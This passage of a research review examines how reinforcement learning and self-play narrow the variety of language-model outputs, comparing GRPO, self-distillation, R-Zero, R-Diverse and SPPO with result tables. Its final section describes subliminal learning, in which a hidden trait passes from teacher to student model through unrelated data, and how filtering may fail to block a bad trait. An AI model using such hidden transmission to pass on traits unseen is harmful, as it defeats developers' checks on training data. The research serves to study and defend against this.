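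The second test used multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The table gives average accuracy over the four subjects.

| Model and training | One try | Best of 16 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

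Averaging the feedback from three demonstrations at a time gave almost the same figures over 16 tries. The pattern did not hold on materials science, where the self-distilled Olmo model was ahead on both measures.

These scores are weaker evidence of lost variety than the path-finding results, because guessing scores well over 16 tries. On biology, Olmo scored 50% on one try and 81% over 16 after GRPO, against 53% and 56% after self-distillation. The GRPO model may have had several useful lines of reasoning, or its answers may just have varied between options. Random guessing can't explain the path-finding results, since a random string of nodes is very unlikely to form a valid route.

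Policy entropy would have been a misleading measure of diversity in the science test, where the self-distilled models had higher entropy than the GRPO models but gained less from extra tries. On the maps, entropy was lower for self-distillation, as expected, but it didn't distinguish plain GRPO from GRPO with the diversity bonus.

### Reinforcement learning can narrow a model too

The ideal result for reinforcement learning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers, but actual training may not. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary reinforcement learning, without self-play, in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They trained a one-layer network to find routes through a graph of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, the number of different correct routes kept falling after training accuracy reached 100%. By the end,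 the network gave a single route for each pair of start and end points. Accuracy on new pairs also fell as variety disappeared.

They prove that this decline is expected when correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0. Once every answer is correct, each update raises the probability of whichever route the network sampled. These updates cancel out on average but not in any particular run, and a route that gets ahead by luck is more likely to be sampled again. The process resembles the loss of rare outputs when a model retrains on finite samples.

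GRPO avoids this cause because it subtracts the group's average score and so makes no update when every answer in the group is correct. It can still lose variety earlier in training, while some answers are wrong. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a KL penalty preserved variety but limited training accuracy, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a route is correct, so it holds neglected routes near their original share even when they are wrong.

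In an earlier experiment, Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5-7B on those of its own answers to word problems that passed a filter. When a larger but imperfect model did the filtering, pass@$k$ fell for large $k$, because on some questions Qwen settled on a wrong answer that the filter accepted. When the filter used the true answers, pass@$k$ didn't decline over the rounds. This is consistent with the loss that Wang and colleagues saw, which pass@$k$ would not have detected, since a model with one correct route left still succeeds. Perfect labels can therefore protect the ability to find a right answer while the number of ways to reach it shrinks.

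### Entropy loss in Absolute Zero

Policy entropy also falls in Absolute Zero, the system in which a model proposes coding tasks and an interpreter supplies the answers. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, trained coding models with 3 and 7 billion parameters this way, and it fell in both, at different speeds. Entropy stayed higher for the proposer than for the solver, and freezing the smaller model's proposer slowed the overall decline. They suggest this is because ordinary self-play updates the model in both roles, which doubles the pressure on it.

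On programming and mathematics tests, the self-play models did better than their starting models with a few tries but worse with many, although this last difference was not statistically significant. So the experiment shows a clear loss of entropy but doesn't establish that the self-play models lost the ability to solve any problems. Chae and colleagues think the changing supply of tasks may help preserve that ability, though they didn't test this separately.

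The proposer's questions became harder during training, and the trained solver wrote longer answers to the harder ones. Rewarding the proposer most for questions that the solver got right half the time lowered final accuracy by 2% and had little effect on entropy, so setting the right difficulty doesn't by itself make the questions varied.

### When the questions run out of variety

R-Zero, a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning, trains two copies of a model. The challenger writes questions, and the solver answers each one several times. The challenger gets the highest reward when about half the solver's answers agree. The solver then trains on the questions, using its own most common answer as the label because R-Zero has no interpreter to check answers. R-Zero also penalises the challenger for repeating wording within a batch.

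*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds instead of the usual three. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests for R-Zero and the paper's modified version of it.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero, round 3 | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 3 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

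The smaller R-Zero model lost almost everything it had gained. The larger one lost about a third of its gain in mathematics, but its average across mathematics and general reasoning tests didn't clearly decline. So this kind of self-play doesn't always collapse after three rounds.

R-Zero's challenger repeated itself in ways that the penalty for repetition within a batch couldn't detect. It reused old questions and put new objects into the same calculation. When GPT-4o compared new questions with similar ones from earlier rounds, it classified 71% as repeats at first and 84% later, even as the penalty fell.

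R-Diverse addresses both habits. It stores the questions from every round and penalises new ones that resemble them. To compare questions, it has a coding model translate each into a short program without the names of the objects, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits looks much like one about cars and wheels. The solver also practises on some earlier questions. Without the stored questions and the penalty based on them, the smaller model's final score dropped from 52.6 to 49.6. R-Diverse reduced repeats from 59% to 53% of new questions, so most were still variations on old ones.

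Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, tried a simpler remedy. For each batch, they blocked a random 15% or 25% of the challenger's vocabulary, apart from tokens needed for formatting. The challenger then can't reproduce a usual question template word for word when any of the template's tokens are blocked, and the blocked tokens change with each batch.

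The unmodified R-Zero runs stalled much earlier than the solver's scores suggest. Between rounds 1 and 2, the solver's average agreement on a question rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with the 4-billion-parameter models, above the limit of 0.7 for useful training questions. The Vendi score also settled early. Self-BLEU stayed flat throughout, so it did not reveal the stall. With 25% of the vocabulary blocked, the effective number of question types was about 15 higher at both model sizes.

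The effect on the solver was mixed. After five rounds, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8% on six mathematics tests with a 25% block, compared with 39.4% without one and 38.9% before training. More than four fifths of the gain over plain R-Zero came from three competition tests with only 100 questions in total. With the smaller model, a 25% block lowered the average from 38.3% to 36.5%, while a 15% block raised it to 39.3%.

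Wrong answers, as well as narrowing questions, may cause R-Zero to stall. According to GPT-4.1-mini, 81% of the larger challenger's stated answers were correct in the first round but only 38% in the fifth. Blocking vocabulary lowered the fifth-round figure slightly, to 32%. To separate the two problems, Dineen and colleagues kept only the questions whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each challenger's questions. The model trained on the blocked challenger's questions averaged 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on the ordinary challenger's. This supports the view that variety helps even when the answers are correct.

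It is unclear how long either remedy extends improvement, because both experiments stopped at round 5. R-Diverse was still improving in that round, and the larger model with a fixed 25% block also peaked then. A version that gradually removed the block peaked in round 3, although it did better than the fixed block in three of the five rounds. These studies measured the variety of the *questions*, but a solver could practise on very different questions and still answer each in only one way.

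### Preference-based self-play over several rounds

The most direct test of narrowing in self-play alignment would measure how varied a model's open-ended answers are, starting with the reference policy and continuing through every round. *RSPO* comes closest. It measures Self-BLEU for SPPO, Wu and colleagues' algorithm, on Mistral-7B, using the first 200 tokens of 16 answers to each prompt. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

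| Penalty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Win rate, round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.758 | 28.5% |
| Reverse KL | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.691 | 34.2% |
| Forward and reverse KL | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.714 | 35.4% |
| $\chi^2$ | 0.745 | 0.740 | 0.739 | 30.0% |

Without a penalty, the overlap between answers, measured by Self-BLEU, rose by only 0.007 from the first round to the third. The table has no figure for the model before self-play, so it would not show a large loss of diversity in the first round. The measurements also stop at the third round, just before the win rate began to fall in the longer run without a penalty. Self-BLEU compares wording, so it might not detect that a model is making the same point in different words, just as it did not detect the repeated questions in R-Zero.

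With a reverse KL penalty, the answers became more varied while the win rate rose, which is good evidence that the win rate can improve without reducing variety. *RSPO* suggests that the reference policy already had several good ways to answer many prompts, and that the penalty helped the trained model keep them.

A drop in quality does not prove a drop in variety. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that SPPO is prone to unstable training and falling performance. They attribute this to the judge, PairRM, which gives confident verdicts on pairs of answers that mean nearly the same thing. Their method, *S-SPPO*, moves each win rate closer to 50% the more similar the two answers are. If the similarity is 0.9 and the judge gives one answer a 90% chance of winning, the training target becomes 54%.

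This correction could also protect variety, because a judge that consistently prefers one of two equivalent phrasings would otherwise eliminate the other for no benefit. *S-SPPO* also pushes apart the model's internal representations of the winning and losing answers. But representations can move apart without the text becoming more varied, so confirming that the method preserves variety would require counting different answers.

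SPIN needs a different comparison because Chen and colleagues designed it to match the distribution of the demonstrations. Its answers should therefore vary about as much as the demonstrators' do, but that variation can't be measured from a single demonstration per prompt. A proper test would collect, say, 50 human answers to each of a few open-ended prompts and compare their range of meanings with that of 50 answers from each round of SPIN.

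The closest evidence comes from related kinds of training. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) followed models through repeated fine-tuning on their own outputs and repeated direct preference optimisation. Both methods steadily reduced variety of wording and meaning in both correct and incorrect answers, although preference optimisation kept slightly more variety of meaning. *DIVE* (2025) reports that variety can recover somewhat if the model draws on a larger pool of its own samples in each round. On two sets of mathematics problems, variety was 10% to 45% higher on its measures than with plain self-improvement, with no loss of quality.

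Nicolicioiu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that RLHF models, trained on human preferences without self-play, produced less varied outputs than models with only supervised fine-tuning. Preference-based self-play probably reduces variety somewhat too, but the study doesn't show whether its repeated rounds reduce variety more than a single round of preference training would.

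### Following rare behaviours through training

The long routes in the path-finding test behaved like a minority of equally good answers. Self-distillation largely abandoned them, although they were correct and earned the same reward as the short ones. A difference in reward can reverse that outcome. For example, a rare correct answer might start with a 5% share, with each demonstration still assumed to quadruple the odds of the answer it shows. If the common answer is also correct, 95% of the demonstrations show it, and one round cuts the rare answer's share to 1.5%. If the common answer is wrong, every demonstration shows the rare one, whose share rises to 17%, 46% and 77% over three rounds.

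Frequency still matters in the second case, because a correct answer has to appear before it can serve as a demonstration. The rarest correct answers may therefore never become more common.

Dialects and minority opinions can't be checked for correctness, so training relies on a judge's score instead. In the image-retraining experiments, the class that the simulated chooser preferred took over. By analogy, a dialect that the judge scores slightly lower should decline, and one that it scores equally could still lose ground to more common dialects. The experiments didn't involve people or opinions, so it is uncertain how quickly real minority views would decline.

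Traits can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a student, built on the same base model, only on those numbers, and it picked up the obsession. They called this *subliminal learning*. It is a worry for self-play because models in successive rounds share an origin, so filtering every visible sign of a bad trait out of the training data might not keep the trait out of the next model.

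Later work casts doubt on how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) examines LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest when that set was of medium size, weaker when it was smaller or larger, and absent when training adjusted all the model's parameters. It also depended on details such as whether training and testing used the same system prompt, a general instruction placed before the user's request. On this evidence, a self-play loop with full fine-tuning is at much less risk from hidden transmission.

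When transmission does occur, the student may acquire other traits besides the one the teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits tend to transfer together, in clusters that appear across the models and types of data it analyses. Early in training, the student picks up what similar traits have in common, and the effects of individual traits become more distinct later. A developer who tests only for the original trait could therefore miss a related one.

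Of reward, frequency and shared origin, reward best predicts whether a rare behaviour will grow or shrink, as long as the judge scores that behaviour differently from the alternatives. When the scores are equal, frequency is the better predictor, and the common behaviour usually wins. Shared origin is the least reliable predictor because its effect depends on the fine-tuning method, and it affects whether a trait can pass to another model rather than whether a rare trait becomes common. This ranking combines separate experiments, none of which varied all three factors together. The teachers in the subliminal-learning experiments also had strong traits, such as an obsession, so those experiments don't show what would happen to a harmful habit that appears in one answer out of a thousand.
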